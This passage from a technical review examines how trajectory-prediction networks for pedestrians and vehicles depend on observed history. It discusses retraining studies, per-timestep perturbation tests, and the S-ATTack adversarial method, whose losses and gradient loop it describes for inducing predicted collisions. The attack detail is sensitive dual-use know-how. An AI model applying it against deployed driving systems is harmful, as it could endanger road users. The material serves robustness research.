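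For Trajectron++, the average effect of history hides larger effects in individual scenes. Using the full history instead of a single timestep reduced its error by between 1.4 and 4.3 centimetres in four of the five scenes, but raised it by 5.9 centimetres in the fifth, ETH. Averaged over all five scenes, the full history reduced the error by only 1.1 centimetres.

### Why removal and retraining give different results

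Removing history from a trained model's input measures how that model responds to a shorter input, while retraining without the history measures how well a model can predict from less. If the error is large when history is removed from the trained model but small after retraining, the removed positions added little useful information, and most of the increase in error came from giving the trained model an unfamiliar input.

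*Adapting to Length Shift* (Xu and Fu, 2024) reports how AgentFormer and other transformers perform on shortened histories, with and without retraining. On the ETH scene, AgentFormer's minADE over 20 candidates was 0.451 metres with eight positions. Without retraining, dropping the two oldest positions raised the error to 0.640 metres, and dropping the six oldest raised it to 0.661. After retraining on the shorter histories, the error was 0.452 metres with six positions and 0.467 with two. Dropping the two oldest positions therefore increased the error by about 19 centimetres without retraining, but only about a millimetre with it.

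Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison in *TaPD* on two traffic models, HiVT and DeMo, the predecessor of DeMo++. The table gives minADE in metres, based on the best of 20 candidates for ETH/UCY, 5 for nuScenes and 6 for Argoverse. The ETH/UCY figures are averages over Xu and Fu's five scenes.

| Model and data | Positions kept | Shortened, not retrained | Shortened, retrained | Full history |
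|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, ETH/UCY | 2 of 8 | 0.333 | 0.243 | 0.233 |
| AgentFormer, nuScenes | 2 of 4 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| HiVT, Argoverse 1 | 5 of 20 | 0.943 | 0.781 | 0.702 |
| DeMo, Argoverse 1 | 5 of 20 | 0.781 | 0.669 | 0.606 |
| DeMo, Argoverse 2 | 10 of 50 | 0.861 | 0.675 | 0.658 |

Retraining removed 60 to 92 percent of the increase in error, leaving a rise of 4 percent for the pedestrians of ETH/UCY and 3 to 11 percent for traffic. Xu and Fu report a larger effect for a small version of HiVT on Argoverse 1, where retraining on 10 positions instead of 30 raised the error by a third. Their result is harder to interpret because they describe the benchmark's standard history as 20 positions and its recordings as 5 seconds long, which is too short for 30 observed positions and 30 future ones.

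Xu and Fu trace the mismatch to two parts of the transformer, the positional encoding and layer normalisation. The positional encoding is a set of numbers that marks each observation's place in the sequence. In AgentFormer these numbers depend on the length of the history, so the same observation is encoded differently when the history is shorter. Layer normalisation rescales the network's internal features to a standard mean and spread, then applies constants learned in training. The means and spreads differed between networks trained on two, six and eight positions, so constants learned for one length do not suit another.

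Their remedy trains one network on several lengths and gives each length its own positional encoding and normalisation. On nuScenes, the error with two positions was 1.92 metres. It rose to 2.13 when all lengths shared a positional encoding and to 2.12 when they shared a normalisation. Sharing also raised the error with the full four positions by about 0.1 metres, so correcting the mismatch doesn't account for all of the gain. Qiu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Observation Length of Trajectory Prediction via Contrastive Learning*, argue that existing architectures can already handle changes in length and don't need additional components.

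A mismatch in sampling rate can increase error even more. Gadzhiev and Morochko trained an LSTM on Argoverse 2 histories with ten positions per second, then tested it on histories thinned to two per second, which left ten observed positions in each. When they filled the gaps by linear interpolation, the ADE was 3.47 metres, almost the same as the 3.43 metres of a network trained on thinned histories. When they filled each gap by repeating the previous position, the ADE was 14.89 metres. When they fed in the ten positions directly, it was 34.02 metres, because the network treated movements over half a second as movements over a tenth of a second.

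Their results at five positions per second also suggest that this LSTM uses more than the newest displacement. Feeding the positions in directly doubles every displacement. Repeating positions makes doubled displacements alternate with zeros, and the newest displacement is a doubled one. A network that used only the newest displacement would make similar errors in both cases, but the error was 17.26 metres with direct input and 7.44 metres with repeated positions. Partly averaging recent displacements would explain the smaller error, though the direct input is also only half as long, which may contribute to the difference.

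### History length and sampling rate for vehicles

In their main experiment, Gadzhiev and Morochko retrained the network for each kind of history. The network had no map or information about neighbours, so the observed track was its only input. They trained on 50,000 scenarios and tested on 24,984, with ten training runs for each setting that covered the full history and three for most of the others.

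| Observed positions | Interval | Time from oldest to newest | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 s | 4.9 s | 3.11 m |
| 25 | 0.2 s | 4.8 s | 3.21 m |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 4.5 s | 3.43 m |
| 5 | 1 s | 4.0 s | 3.75 m |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 2.0 s | 3.54 m |
| 5 | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | 3.61 m |
| 5 | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 3.62 m |

Keeping a long history but reducing the rate from ten positions per second to one raised the error by 20 percent. Keeping the high rate but only the last five positions, which span 0.4 seconds, raised it by 16 percent. With this short history, the network still had a much smaller error than the constant-velocity model, which had an error of 4.40 metres at the same rate. The network kept about 60 percent of the advantage over constant velocity that it had with the full history.

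The rows with half-second intervals give an idea of what very old positions are worth. Extending the history from 2.0 to 4.5 seconds reduced the error from 3.54 to 3.43 metres, or by 3 percent. (The networks for five and two positions per second may not have finished improving. Most of their runs reached their best validation error in the last few rounds of training, so more training could narrow the gap to the full record.)

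Models that use maps benefit less consistently from a longer history. In the STEP benchmark, Schumann and colleagues retrained four such models on Argoverse 2 with 1.5 or 4.5 seconds of history, at intervals of 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1 seconds. The models also received the positions of neighbouring road users. The longer history gave a lower minADE in only six of the twelve comparisons between short and long histories at the same interval.

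The four models responded very differently to the longer history. Wayformer improved by 6 to 10 percent at all three intervals. AutoBot did not improve at any of them, and its error at the 0.25-second interval rose from 1.484 to 2.318 metres. The shortest interval generally gave the poorest results, which Schumann and colleagues think may come from overfitting to very small differences between positions.

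However, each setting had only one training run. When Schumann and colleagues trained the models nine times on different divisions of the data, AutoBot's results varied widely, while Wayformer's varied little. AutoBot's large losses are therefore weak evidence that old positions do harm. Wayformer, whose training was the most repeatable, consistently did better with a longer history.

When Fan and colleagues retrained DeMo, which also uses a map, with different history lengths, it gained most from the first additional second. On Argoverse 2, its minADE was 0.675 metres with one second of history, 0.661 with two and 0.658 with five. On Argoverse 1, it fell from 0.669 with half a second to 0.634 with one second and 0.606 with two. A map may make earlier movement less informative, since the lane ahead already shows where a car will slow or turn, but none of these studies compared history lengths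 in the same model with and without a map.

### How far redundancy explains the results

The usual explanation is that older positions repeat information in the newest ones. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, the correlations between observed displacements ranged from 0.91 to 1.0 and were highest between neighbouring timesteps. The paper concludes that the older displacements are redundant and probably act as noise in the networks.

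Retraining provides better evidence of redundancy than those correlations, because it tests directly whether the old displacements improve the forecast. The correlations are high partly because some people walk east and others west, while each person's displacements resemble one another. Even with a correlation of 0.91, a person can still change direction or speed within a track. If displacements in one coordinate have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres across pedestrians, the best linear estimate of the newest displacement from one correlated with it at 0.91 has a typical error of 0.17 metres, which adds up to 2 metres if repeated over twelve forecast timesteps. An old displacement is therefore a poor substitute for the newest one, even if it adds little once the newest one is known.

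Fan and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the missing part of a vehicle's history from the remaining part and the map. Given the last second of an Argoverse 2 history, it reconstructed the preceding four seconds with a minADE of 0.38 metres over six candidates. Given the last four seconds, it reconstructed the missing first second to within 0.10 metres. Much of the older track was thus predictable from the recent part. When the forecasting model had only one second of observations, adding the reconstructed history reduced its error only slightly, from 0.621 to 0.617 metres.

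Like the linear predictors, networks can divide weight among nearly equal displacements in different ways with about the same accuracy on clean tracks. This may explain why the older displacements had irregular shares in the gradient study. The researchers took the irregularity as a sign that old displacements aren't predictive, but weights on strongly correlated inputs can fluctuate even when the inputs carry useful information.

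What a model uses also depends on its training data. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) measured this with Shapley values, which measure the average improvement each input brings when added to different combinations of the other inputs. They treated the predicted road user's whole past as one input and removed it by replacing it with a motionless track. In Trajectron++ and other models, this input contributed the most, and neighbours contributed almost nothing on ETH/UCY, nuScenes and recordings from Stanford's campus. In basketball games, where players constantly react to each other, removing the other players from Trajectron++'s input raised its minADE by 36 percent.

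The method can't rank timesteps because it treats the past as a single input. It shows that, with the same architecture, an input can look useless on one dataset and matter on another. Makansi and colleagues warn that a small Shapley value doesn't prove an input has no influence on the real future, since the model may not have learned to use it.

In a trial run by Gadzhiev and Morochko, an LSTM that received only positions had a validation error of 12.3 metres, against 4.3 for the constant-velocity model. The positions contained everything needed to calculate velocity, but the network did not learn to do so. The LSTM improved after the researchers added the displacements between positions as inputs. They also changed how they scaled the inputs and when training could stop, so the displacements may not account for all of the improvement.

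### Where longer histories help

Most of the evidence that two positions are nearly enough to predict a pedestrian's path comes from ETH/UCY. Gadzhiev and Morochko's results on Argoverse 2 partly agree with it. For the 1,589 pedestrians in their test set, the constant-velocity model was more accurate than the LSTM at every sampling rate, and the LSTM's error was 8 percent higher even with all 50 positions. But vehicles made up 92 percent of the test set and the network wasn't given the type of road user, so it may have learned to forecast pedestrians as if they were slow cars.

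Older positions improve forecasts more for vehicles, particularly when the alternative is less than a second of history. A few tenths of a second are enough to estimate speed, but a car's braking or steering takes longer to show. The benefit might be greatest before turns, but Gadzhiev and Morochko did not report their five-position results separately for turns and straight motion. They did so for the sampling rate. Reducing it from ten positions per second to one raised the error by 21.5 percent on turns and 20.3 percent on straight motion. They think the figures are similar because they defined a turn by the motion after the moment of the forecast, and the history before many turns is nearly straight.

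Uhlemann and colleagues argue that history should matter most when pedestrians change what they are doing, for example by stopping or setting off. All the models they examined, including those with eight observed timesteps, failed on their example of such a change. Neither they nor the retraining studies report errors separately for these changes, so an average dominated by steady motion could hide a benefit from history in these cases.

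Older positions can also reveal errors in the newest one. If a pedestrian has walked steadily for seven timesteps and the newest position is half a metre to one side, only the older positions in that track suggest that the newest may be wrong. Such jumps are rare in clean data, so a network can reach a low training error without learning to check the newest position against the rest.

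## Experiments that disturb one timestep at a time

Retraining on shorter histories shows how much old positions help a model, but not what happens when only one observed position is wrong. Three studies address this more directly. Saadatnejad and colleagues added noise to one observed position at a time, and Gibson and colleagues perturbed each part of a road user's state separately at each timestep. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TRAJPAC*, moved all the positions at once, thousands of times, and fitted a linear model to estimate each position's effect.

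| Study | Models | Data | Size of perturbation | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saadatnejad and colleagues | Unnamed pedestrian model or models | Pedestrian tracks | Up to 0.2 m | Change in the forecast or its error |
| Gibson and colleagues | Trajectron++, AgentFormer | mini-nuScenes | 40 m for position | Percentage rise in ADE |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Trajectron++, AgentFormer, MemoNet, MID | ETH/UCY | Up to 0.03 m per coordinate | Weights of a fitted linear model |

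The largest perturbation is more than a thousand times the smallest, which makes a large difference to what each study can show.

### Noise on one pedestrian position

Saadatnejad and colleagues added random noise of at most 0.2 metres to each observed position in turn. The noise had the largest effect at the last observed position, where their optimised attack also tends to put its larger displacements. They concluded that the predictors depend too much on that position. They published the values for each timestep only as a curve and did not name the model they tested. They ran most of their main experiments on D-Pool, a network that uses the relative positions and velocities of neighbours.

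Even cautious predictors can be most sensitive to the last position, so a peak there doesn't by itself show that a model depends on it too much. For example, when a straight line is fitted to nine positions, the number that D-Pool receives, an error of 0.2 metres in the last position moves the twelve forecast positions by 0.16 metres on average, and the same error in the first position moves them by 0.12 metres. A constant-velocity predictor is also most sensitive to the last position, but the same error there moves its forecast by 1.5 metres on average.

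It is also unclear whether the curve measures the effect on prediction error, as the paper's text says, or the average change in the predictions, as the caption says. The two could give curves of quite different shapes. D-Pool's ADE on the test set is 0.57 metres. If a forecast position is that far from the true one, moving it 1 metre in a random direction raises the error by about half a metre on average. Moving it 0.1 metres raises the error by less than half a centimetre on average, because moves towards the true position nearly cancel moves away from it. A tenfold difference in movement therefore produces more than a hundredfold difference in error. If the curve shows error, the older positions may have more influence on the forecast than the curve suggests.

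### Perturbing every input of two traffic models

Gibson and colleagues trained Trajectron++ and AgentFormer on mini-nuScenes, a small subset of nuScenes, and compared their sensitivity to different inputs. Both models received state histories and an image of the map. Trajectron++ also received a graph of road users.

The researchers used five types of perturbation. Three don't depend on the model: adding random noise, adding a constant, and setting values to zero (occlusion). The other two use the model's gradients. One adds a multiple of the gradient itself, so the values with the steepest gradients change most. The other, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every value by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the model's training loss.

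For each perturbation, the researchers recorded the percentage rise in ADE. They compared quartiles rather than averages because these scores included extreme outliers. An input counted as the most sensitive only if the first quartile, median and third quartile of its scores were all higher than those of every other input.

Predictions were by far the most sensitive to state history. In the preprint, when every input was perturbed by the same total amount, the median score for state history was at least 300 times that of any other input. The researchers then perturbed each part of the state separately at each timestep. In Trajectron++, almost all the sensitivity came from the two coordinates of the newest position and the two components of the newest velocity. In the published version, the median rise in error from perturbing older timesteps was below 10 percent.

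Despite the low median, small changes to the map could greatly increase the error of individual forecasts. Using FGSM to change each value in the map image by 0.025, which Gibson and colleagues describe as undetectable, raised the ADE of one Trajectron++ forecast from 1.34 to 4.79 metres. A similar change raised the ADE of an AgentFormer forecast from 0.10 to 1.04 metres. Both models can make good forecasts without a map, but a map image has so many values that small, well-chosen changes can add up. As the researchers increased the image perturbation, forecasts also switched frequently from one kind of manoeuvre to another, which may explain some of the large jumps in error.

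### Why the newest state dominates

Gibson and colleagues attribute the dominance of the newest state to how the two models construct their output. Trajectron++ starts its equations of motion from the current position and velocity, and AgentFormer adds the current position back at the end. In both models, an error in the newest state can therefore reach the forecast without passing through the neural network.

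They tested this explanation on Trajectron++ by perturbing the history that the network received while giving the equations of motion the correct starting state. The median sensitivity to state history fell to 83.4 percent, about the same as the 85.5 percent for the map image. Most of the original sensitivity therefore came from the starting state rather than from what the network had learned about the history.

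This result depends heavily on the size of the perturbations. Gibson and colleagues set them to half the range of each input, which was 40 metres for position. If the forecast actions stay the same, a 40-metre error in the starting position shifts every forecast position by about 40 metres. In the Trajectron++ map example, where the original ADE was 1.34 metres, this offset alone raises the error by nearly 3,000 percent. In the AgentFormer example, where it was 0.097 metres, the rise is about 41,000 percent. An average error of less than 10 centimetres is very low for a traffic forecast, and one likely reason is that the preprint reports sensitivities on the models' training data.

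An error of 40 metres between two nuScenes observations implies a speed of 80 metres per second, so the training data probably contained nothing like it. The network's response may also have levelled off, because Trajectron++ encodes histories with LSTMs, whose hidden values stay between −1 and 1. The offset in the starting position keeps growing with the error, so a large enough perturbation will make the starting state look dominant even if the network is very sensitive to small errors.

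The test also perturbed position and velocity separately. In a working car, a tracker may calculate velocity from successive positions, so an error in the newest position can affect both. At the nuScenes interval, a 0.2-metre error moves the end of a 6-second constant-velocity forecast by 2.6 metres, of which 2.4 metres come from the velocity error. For small, realistic faults, the velocity error therefore matters much more than the 40-metre offset would suggest.

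### Two accounts of AgentFormer

Gibson and colleagues reported different results for AgentFormer in their preprint and published version. In the January 2024 preprint, they reported that AgentFormer's sensitivity was spread across the observed timesteps, unlike that of Trajectron++, and suggested that targeted attacks might therefore be easier to construct against Trajectron++. In the version published that July, they reported that almost all the sensitivity of both models was in the newest position and velocity.

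The researchers called the preprint's AgentFormer analysis preliminary. It used only random noise, and its comparison of timesteps covered only positions. They expected their key results to hold in a fuller analysis, but those for AgentFormer changed. The published version should take precedence because it covers more of the model's inputs.

AgentFormer's sensitivity can be concentrated in the newest state even though its older positions still seem to matter far more than those of Trajectron++. In the published results, the median rise in error for older timesteps was below 167 percent for AgentFormer and below 10 percent for Trajectron++. If the original error is 1 metre, a 167 percent rise adds 1.67 metres, which is small compared with a 40-metre offset but large compared with most forecasting errors.

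This fits the tests on shortened pedestrian histories by Uhlemann and colleagues, in which AgentFormer lost far more accuracy than Trajectron++.

It is harder to explain why the newest position didn't stand out in the preprint, since adding it back at the end should have produced a large offset there too. The researchers may have added the noise after the software had stored the correct last position, but the preprint does not describe this step in enough detail to tell.

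### From a wrong velocity to a sudden stop

Gibson and colleagues also tested whether a perturbed history could change an automated car's plan. They used a recorded scene in which the automated car follows a human-driven car. Trajectron++ forecast the path of the car in front. A simple planner then chose the automated car's next positions to get as close as possible to a goal while staying on the road and keeping a minimum distance from each forecast position.

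When the researchers set the most recent velocity to zero, Trajectron++ forecast that the car in front would stop. The planner then kept the automated car at its current position for every planned timestep, although it was travelling at 17.6 metres per second (about 63 kilometres per hour).

No real car could follow this plan. The planner limits how far the car can move between timesteps but not how quickly it can slow down, so it can plan to go from full speed to a standstill at once. Even with hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, a car at that speed would need 2.2 seconds and 19 metres to stop. A planner with a braking limit might have planned to brake hard or change lanes. The test also covers only one scene and one plan. A working car makes new forecasts several times a second, so it might recover once it receives a correct velocity.

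Still, this perturbation is more plausible than a 40-metre jump. For example, a tracker that has just detected a car may report a velocity of zero because it has no earlier position to compare with. Trajectron++ is also least protected against this kind of fault, because its equations of motion start from the wrong velocity even if the older positions clearly show a moving car.

The researchers produced a similar stop by perturbing the map image, which raised the forecast's ADE from 1.97 to 26.52 metres. But this perturbation changed each value by 20, which is 800 times as much as the undetectable one.

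### Finding critical steps with a fitted model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues studied much smaller errors. They took one pedestrian at a time and allowed each coordinate of every observed position to vary by up to 3 centimetres, for that pedestrian and for the neighbours. They drew thousands of random histories within these limits, ran the model on each, and recorded the ADE of the best of 20 forecasts. Then they fitted a function that estimates this error from the coordinates:

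$$\widetilde{\Delta}(X) = X\cdot\alpha + \beta$$

Here $X$ contains all the coordinates, $\alpha$ gives each one a weight, and $\beta$ is a constant. The researchers chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimize the largest gap between estimated and recorded errors. With enough samples, they could state with 99 percent confidence that the gap would not exceed this maximum for at least 99 percent of histories drawn in the same way. The method is named after this type of guarantee, which is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

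A large weight means that a small change in that coordinate has a large effect on the error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues call observed positions with large weights critical steps. They examined the critical steps for one pedestrian in Zara2, a UCY scene, using Trajectron++, AgentFormer, MemoNet and MID. MemoNet forecasts by recalling similar paths from its training data, and MID is a diffusion model that gradually turns random noise into a path.

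Positions closer to the present were more likely to be critical. The pedestrian's own path was often more critical than those of neighbours, which fits the finding by Makansi and colleagues that models rely mainly on the past path of the person being predicted. Both results come from a single pedestrian, so they are much weaker evidence about timesteps than the use of four models might suggest.

The last position might also have a small weight for a geometric reason, even in a model that depends on it heavily. The weights measure changes in forecast error, so they depend on the direction of the original error. Suppose a pedestrian is walking north and the forecast is too far east. Shifting the last position east moves the forecast further from the true path and raises the ADE. A small shift north moves the forecast by a similar amount, but at right angles to the original error, so the ADE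 hardly changes. The northward coordinate would receive a weight near zero even though the model responded to it.

Measuring how far the forecast moves from the original, which the researchers call pure robustness, does not solve this problem. That distance tends to grow whichever way a position moves, so its graph is roughly V-shaped. The best straight line through a symmetrical V is flat, so the fitted weight can be close to zero even for a very influential position.

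Random variation also makes the weights harder to estimate, because these models can produce different forecasts from identical histories. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues raised the permitted error from 3 to 10 centimetres for one pedestrian in Zara1, the largest distance they recorded between the original and perturbed Trajectron++ forecasts rose only from 0.37 to 0.43 metres. That distance should have roughly tripled if the perturbations had caused all of it, so most of the 0.37 metres was probably random variation. MemoNet's largest distance rose from 0.23 to 0.49 metres, so its response to the perturbation is easier to see.

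The method was mainly meant to check whether small errors in the input history could make a forecast badly wrong. With errors of up to 3 centimetres, the researchers found histories that pushed AgentFormer's ADE above 1 metre for 13 of 15 pedestrians, but found such histories for only 4 with Trajectron++. The two models had similar average errors on the original histories, at 0.39 and 0.43 metres.

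Trajectron++ was thus the less fragile of the two in this test, even though Gibson and colleagues found that its sensitivity was more concentrated in the newest state. A model that relies almost entirely on one timestep can still be fairly stable if it responds only modestly to a small error there, whereas small errors at several timesteps may combine to make a model fragile if its sensitivity is spread over many of them.

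### A recent test on a related task

All the trajectory models in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier. No one appears to have published a comparable test of a current predictor such as QCNet or DeMo++. Salehi and colleagues tested DeMo++ and four other models under increasing levels of noise in 2026, but they did not break the results down by timestep.

The closest recent equivalent is a study of occupancy forecasting, in which models divide the space around a car into small cubes, label each one as empty or as part of an object such as a car or building, and forecast how the labels will change. *OccStress* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) severely corrupted one observed state at a time in 4,519 nuScenes samples and left the others correct. It tested five models, which forecast 3 seconds ahead from states half a second apart.

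The researchers measured accuracy by the overlap between forecast and true labels, averaged over object types. Corrupting the newest state reduced this score by 17 to 23 percent, depending on the model. Corrupting the state from 1.5 seconds earlier, the oldest that all five models used, reduced it by 0.1 to 1.2 percent. OccWorld and DOME were more sensitive to recent history than I²-World and GenieDrive, which depended more sharply on the newest state.

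This pattern resembles the trajectory results but may have a different cause. Much of a street scene consists of roads, buildings and plants, which do not move, so a model can forecast them well by copying the newest state, without estimating velocity. Occupancy models also have no single last position that an output stage adds back to the whole forecast, so Gibson and colleagues' explanation for AgentFormer does not directly apply.

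Zheng and colleagues also found that a component designed to use history may help a model for other reasons. I²-World combines stored features from earlier states with those of the current state. When the researchers replaced the earlier features with copies of the current ones, the model's scene reconstruction score rose slightly, from 81.9 to 83.4, and blurring some of the copies raised it to as much as 83.8. They suggest that part of the component's benefit comes from smoothing and extra capacity, not from information about the past. The test measured reconstruction, not forecasting, but it shows why having a history component is poor evidence that a model has learned to use history.

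### Built-in and learned dependence

Gibson and colleagues leave separating learned from built-in dependence to future work, but their test with a correct starting state provides a way to do it. Perturbing only the state that goes into the output stage measures the dependence built into the architecture, while perturbing only the network's input measures what the network has learned. The same test with errors of 0.2 metres would show how the two compare in ordinary use.

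For small errors, the learned part can be much larger than the built-in part. In RED, the recurrent pedestrian network from the gradient study, the estimated weight on the last position was about 10.6 at the twelfth forecast timestep. Adding the last position back contributes only 1 of this. The other 9.6 comes from the network, which learned from its training data to extend the newest displacement.

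Trajectron++ has much of this behaviour built in. If its network predicts no acceleration or turning, the equations of motion carry the car forward at its current velocity. The network has to learn when to depart from constant velocity, whereas RED has to learn the extrapolation itself. Two models can therefore respond to a wrong velocity in nearly the same way, one mainly because of its architecture and the other because of its training.

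This difference affects which errors further training could correct. Suppose the last observed position of a car is half a metre too far left and the older positions make the error obvious. AgentFormer's network could forecast relative positions half a metre further right, which would cancel the error when the model adds the last position back. Trajectron++ must start its path from the wrong position, and its network can only forecast actions that steer the car back to the right. The first few forecast positions would therefore remain wrong even if the network detected the error.

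## Attacks that may move each observed pedestrian position

In tests that disturb one timestep at a time, the experimenter chooses which position to change. An optimised attack can move every observed position, so how it distributes the movement among them is also a result. Saadatnejad and colleagues built such an attack for pedestrian models, S-ATTack ("Socially-ATTended ATTack"), which is designed to make a model predict that two people will collide.

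### The goal and the size limit

The researchers perturb the history of each pedestrian in the scene in turn, leaving everyone else's as recorded. The neighbours' forecasts can still change because the models take nearby people into account. An attack succeeds if the chosen pedestrian's forecast position comes within 0.2 metres of a neighbour's at any of the 12 forecast timesteps.

Each observed position, from the oldest to the newest, may move by at most 0.2 metres. But the published algorithm applies this limit to each coordinate separately, so a position could move 0.28 metres diagonally.

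### Three losses

The search works by reducing a single number, called a loss. Let $d_{j,t}$ be the forecast distance between the chosen pedestrian and neighbour $j$ at forecast timestep $t$. With 5 neighbours and 12 timesteps there are 60 such distances, and only one has to fall below 0.2 metres for the attack to succeed. Saadatnejad and colleagues compared three losses, each with a different method for selecting which distance to reduce.

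The simplest combines all the distances:

$$L_1 = \sqrt{\sum_{j,t} d_{j,t}^2}$$

Because this loss squares the distances, it gives more weight to neighbours who are farther away, although the paper describes it as giving every neighbour the same attention. Shortening a 10-metre distance by a centimetre lowers the loss ten times as much as shortening a 1-metre distance by the same amount. The search therefore favours reducing the distances to the people who are least likely to collide.

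The second loss, called hard attention, uses only the smallest distance and adds a penalty for the size of the perturbation $R$:

$$L_2 = \min_{j,t} d_{j,t} + 0.1\,\lVert R\rVert$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the coordinate changes. The weakness of this loss is that the nearest neighbour isn't always the easiest to hit. A model may respond strongly to changes that bring the pedestrian towards someone further away, and hardly at all to changes that bring the pedestrian towards the nearest neighbour.

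The third loss, soft attention, lets the search find its own target. It gives each distance a weight $w_{j,t}$, with the weights adding up to one, and adjusts the weights $W$ and the perturbation together:

$$L_3 = \sum_{j,t} w_{j,t}\tanh(d_{j,t}) + 0.1\,\lVert R\rVert - 0.5\,\lVert W\rVert$$

Tanh rises steeply near zero and flattens at larger values, so at equal weight, a neighbour half a metre away has about 80 times as much influence on the search as one 3 metres away. The last term favours concentrating the weight on one distance, because $\lVert W\rVert$ is then largest. The weights start equal, and near the end of the search one neighbour at one timestep has almost all the weight. The name S-ATTack normally refers to this version.

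### The gradient loop

S-ATTack reduces the loss by projected gradient descent, starting from the recorded history. In each round it runs the model on the perturbed history and moves every observed coordinate in proportion to its gradient, within the cap. It stops after 100 rounds, or sooner if the forecasts collide.

The search stops at the first collision, so the final perturbation is roughly the size needed to cause one. Other perturbations within the cap might do more damage.

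### Collision rates before and after the attack

The six models date from 2016 to about 2020 and represent neighbours differently. Social-LSTM, Social GAN and D-Pool pool the features of nearby people, Social-Attention weights neighbours by attention, and Social-STGCNN links them in a graph. PECNet combines attention with a network that samples different possible futures.

| Model | Collisions, clean history | Collisions, attacked | Average perturbation per position |
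|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 0.031 m |
| Social-Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 0.057 m |
| Social GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 0.034 m |
| D-Pool | 7.3% | 88.0% | 0.042 m |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 0.11 m |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 0.071 m |

The last two models, Social-STGCNN and PECNet, appear more robust, but they were also tested on different data. The first four models received nine observed positions from TrajNet++, a benchmark that combines ETH, UCY and a third set of pedestrian recordings. The last two received eight. Social-STGCNN used its own preparation of ETH and UCY, and PECNet used drone recordings made on Stanford's campus. The attack has fewer targets in a scene with fewer people close together, so the difference in robustness may not come from the models.

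The averages also don't show how far individual positions move. For D-Pool, an average of 0.042 metres over nine positions comes to 0.38 metres in total. If that total were split equally between two positions, each would move 0.19 metres, almost the cap.

On D-Pool, the researchers compared the three losses with random noise.

| Perturbation | Collisions | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 17.6% | 0.199 m |
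| All distances | 44.7% | 0.179 m |
| Hard attention | 84.8% | 0.041 m |
| Soft attention | 88.0% | 0.042 m |

Random noise nearly five times as large as the soft-attention perturbation caused a fifth as many collisions. By this measure, errors of 20 centimetres in random directions are much less harmful to D-Pool than chosen errors of 4 centimetres. The comparison somewhat overstates the attack's advantage if, as seems likely, each history received only one draw of noise, while the attack could try up to 100 perturbations and keep the first that worked. Noise still more than doubled the collision rate, which was 7.3 percent for unperturbed histories.

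Choosing a target accounts for most of the attack's success. Letting the search learn its target (soft attention) instead of always taking the nearest (hard attention) raised the success rate by only about 3 percentage points and did not reduce the average perturbation. In one scene illustrated in the paper, though, soft attention found a more distant but easier target and needed a perturbation of 1.4 centimetres per position, compared with 4 centimetres for hard attention. The loss that combines all the distances produces large perturbations, probably because it has no size penalty and its failed searches run for all 100 rounds.

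Success rates like these are lower bounds, because a gradient search can miss perturbations that would have worked. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent in their 3-centimetre test. It succeeded in only about a third of the 17 cases where their own method pushed the ADE of Trajectron++ or AgentFormer above 1 metre. Part of the difference may be luck, because the forecasts vary randomly and drawing thousands of them produces more bad ones.

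### Transfer to other models

Saadatnejad and colleagues also took the four models that share the TrajNet++ data and fed each one perturbations computed for the others. Across the twelve pairings, collision rates ranged from 40.8 to 88.4 percent and averaged 69 percent. An attacker might therefore need access only to a model similar to the victim's.

The highest of these rates is 88.4 percent, for perturbations computed for Social-LSTM and applied to D-Pool. This is slightly more than the 88.0 percent from attacking D-Pool directly, which is odd because a perturbation just large enough to make one model forecast a collision would normally fail in many cases on another. The perturbations in this test may have been larger than those in the main results. The paper doesn't give their average size, but the one it illustrates, computed for D-Pool, averages 0.151 metres, more than three times D-Pool's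 usual figure.

Perturbations computed for one model don't always make another less accurate. In the STEP benchmark, Schumann and colleagues found that ADAPT, a newer predictor, was about as accurate on histories perturbed for other models as on clean ones, and sometimes more accurate, especially when no position moved by more than half a metre. They suggest this may be because their attack smooths the perturbed paths to keep curvature and acceleration reasonable. They measured forecast error rather than collisions, so their results can't be compared directly with collision results.

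### Models that steer people apart

The transferred perturbations hardly affected the social-force model, a set of hand-written equations from the 1990s in which pedestrians repel one another. Its collision rate was zero on clean histories and between 0.6 and 1.3 percent on perturbed ones. Saadatnejad and colleagues attribute this robustness to the model's explicit rule for avoiding collisions, and note that it forecasts less accurately than the neural networks.

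This result is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers didn't optimise a perturbation against the social-force model itself. The test could also fail to detect that the model is very sensitive to the history, because the model's forecast could move by several metres and still keep clear of everyone.

The neural networks also have some ability to avoid collisions. In one scene, the researchers held the neighbours' forecasts fixed during the search, so the attack could not account for their reactions. The search steered the chosen pedestrian to where a neighbour had been heading, but when the model received the perturbed history, it also moved the neighbour's forecast, and the two did not collide. The ordinary attack had succeeded in the same scene, so it has to account for how the model will move the neighbours, though a single scene can't show how often this matters.

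The perturbation needed to cause a collision also varies by model. In one scene from the workshop version of the paper, it averaged 0.9 centimetres for Social-LSTM, 2.8 centimetres for Social-Attention and 2.9 centimetres for D-Pool. The full paper reports that, in what appears to be the same scene, Social-Attention and D-Pool changed their forecasts to avoid the collision but Social-LSTM did not, which would explain why the first two required larger perturbations.

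In another experiment, the researchers set two pedestrians on crossing paths and varied the forecast timestep at which they would meet. They ran 1,000 cases with a little Gaussian noise for each timestep. Later collisions should be easier to avoid, since the model has more time to alter the paths. But the collision rates of Social-LSTM and D-Pool did not fall steadily as the meeting came later, and both models were more prone to collisions at some timesteps in the middle of the forecast. The researchers suspect a bias in the training data or the architecture.

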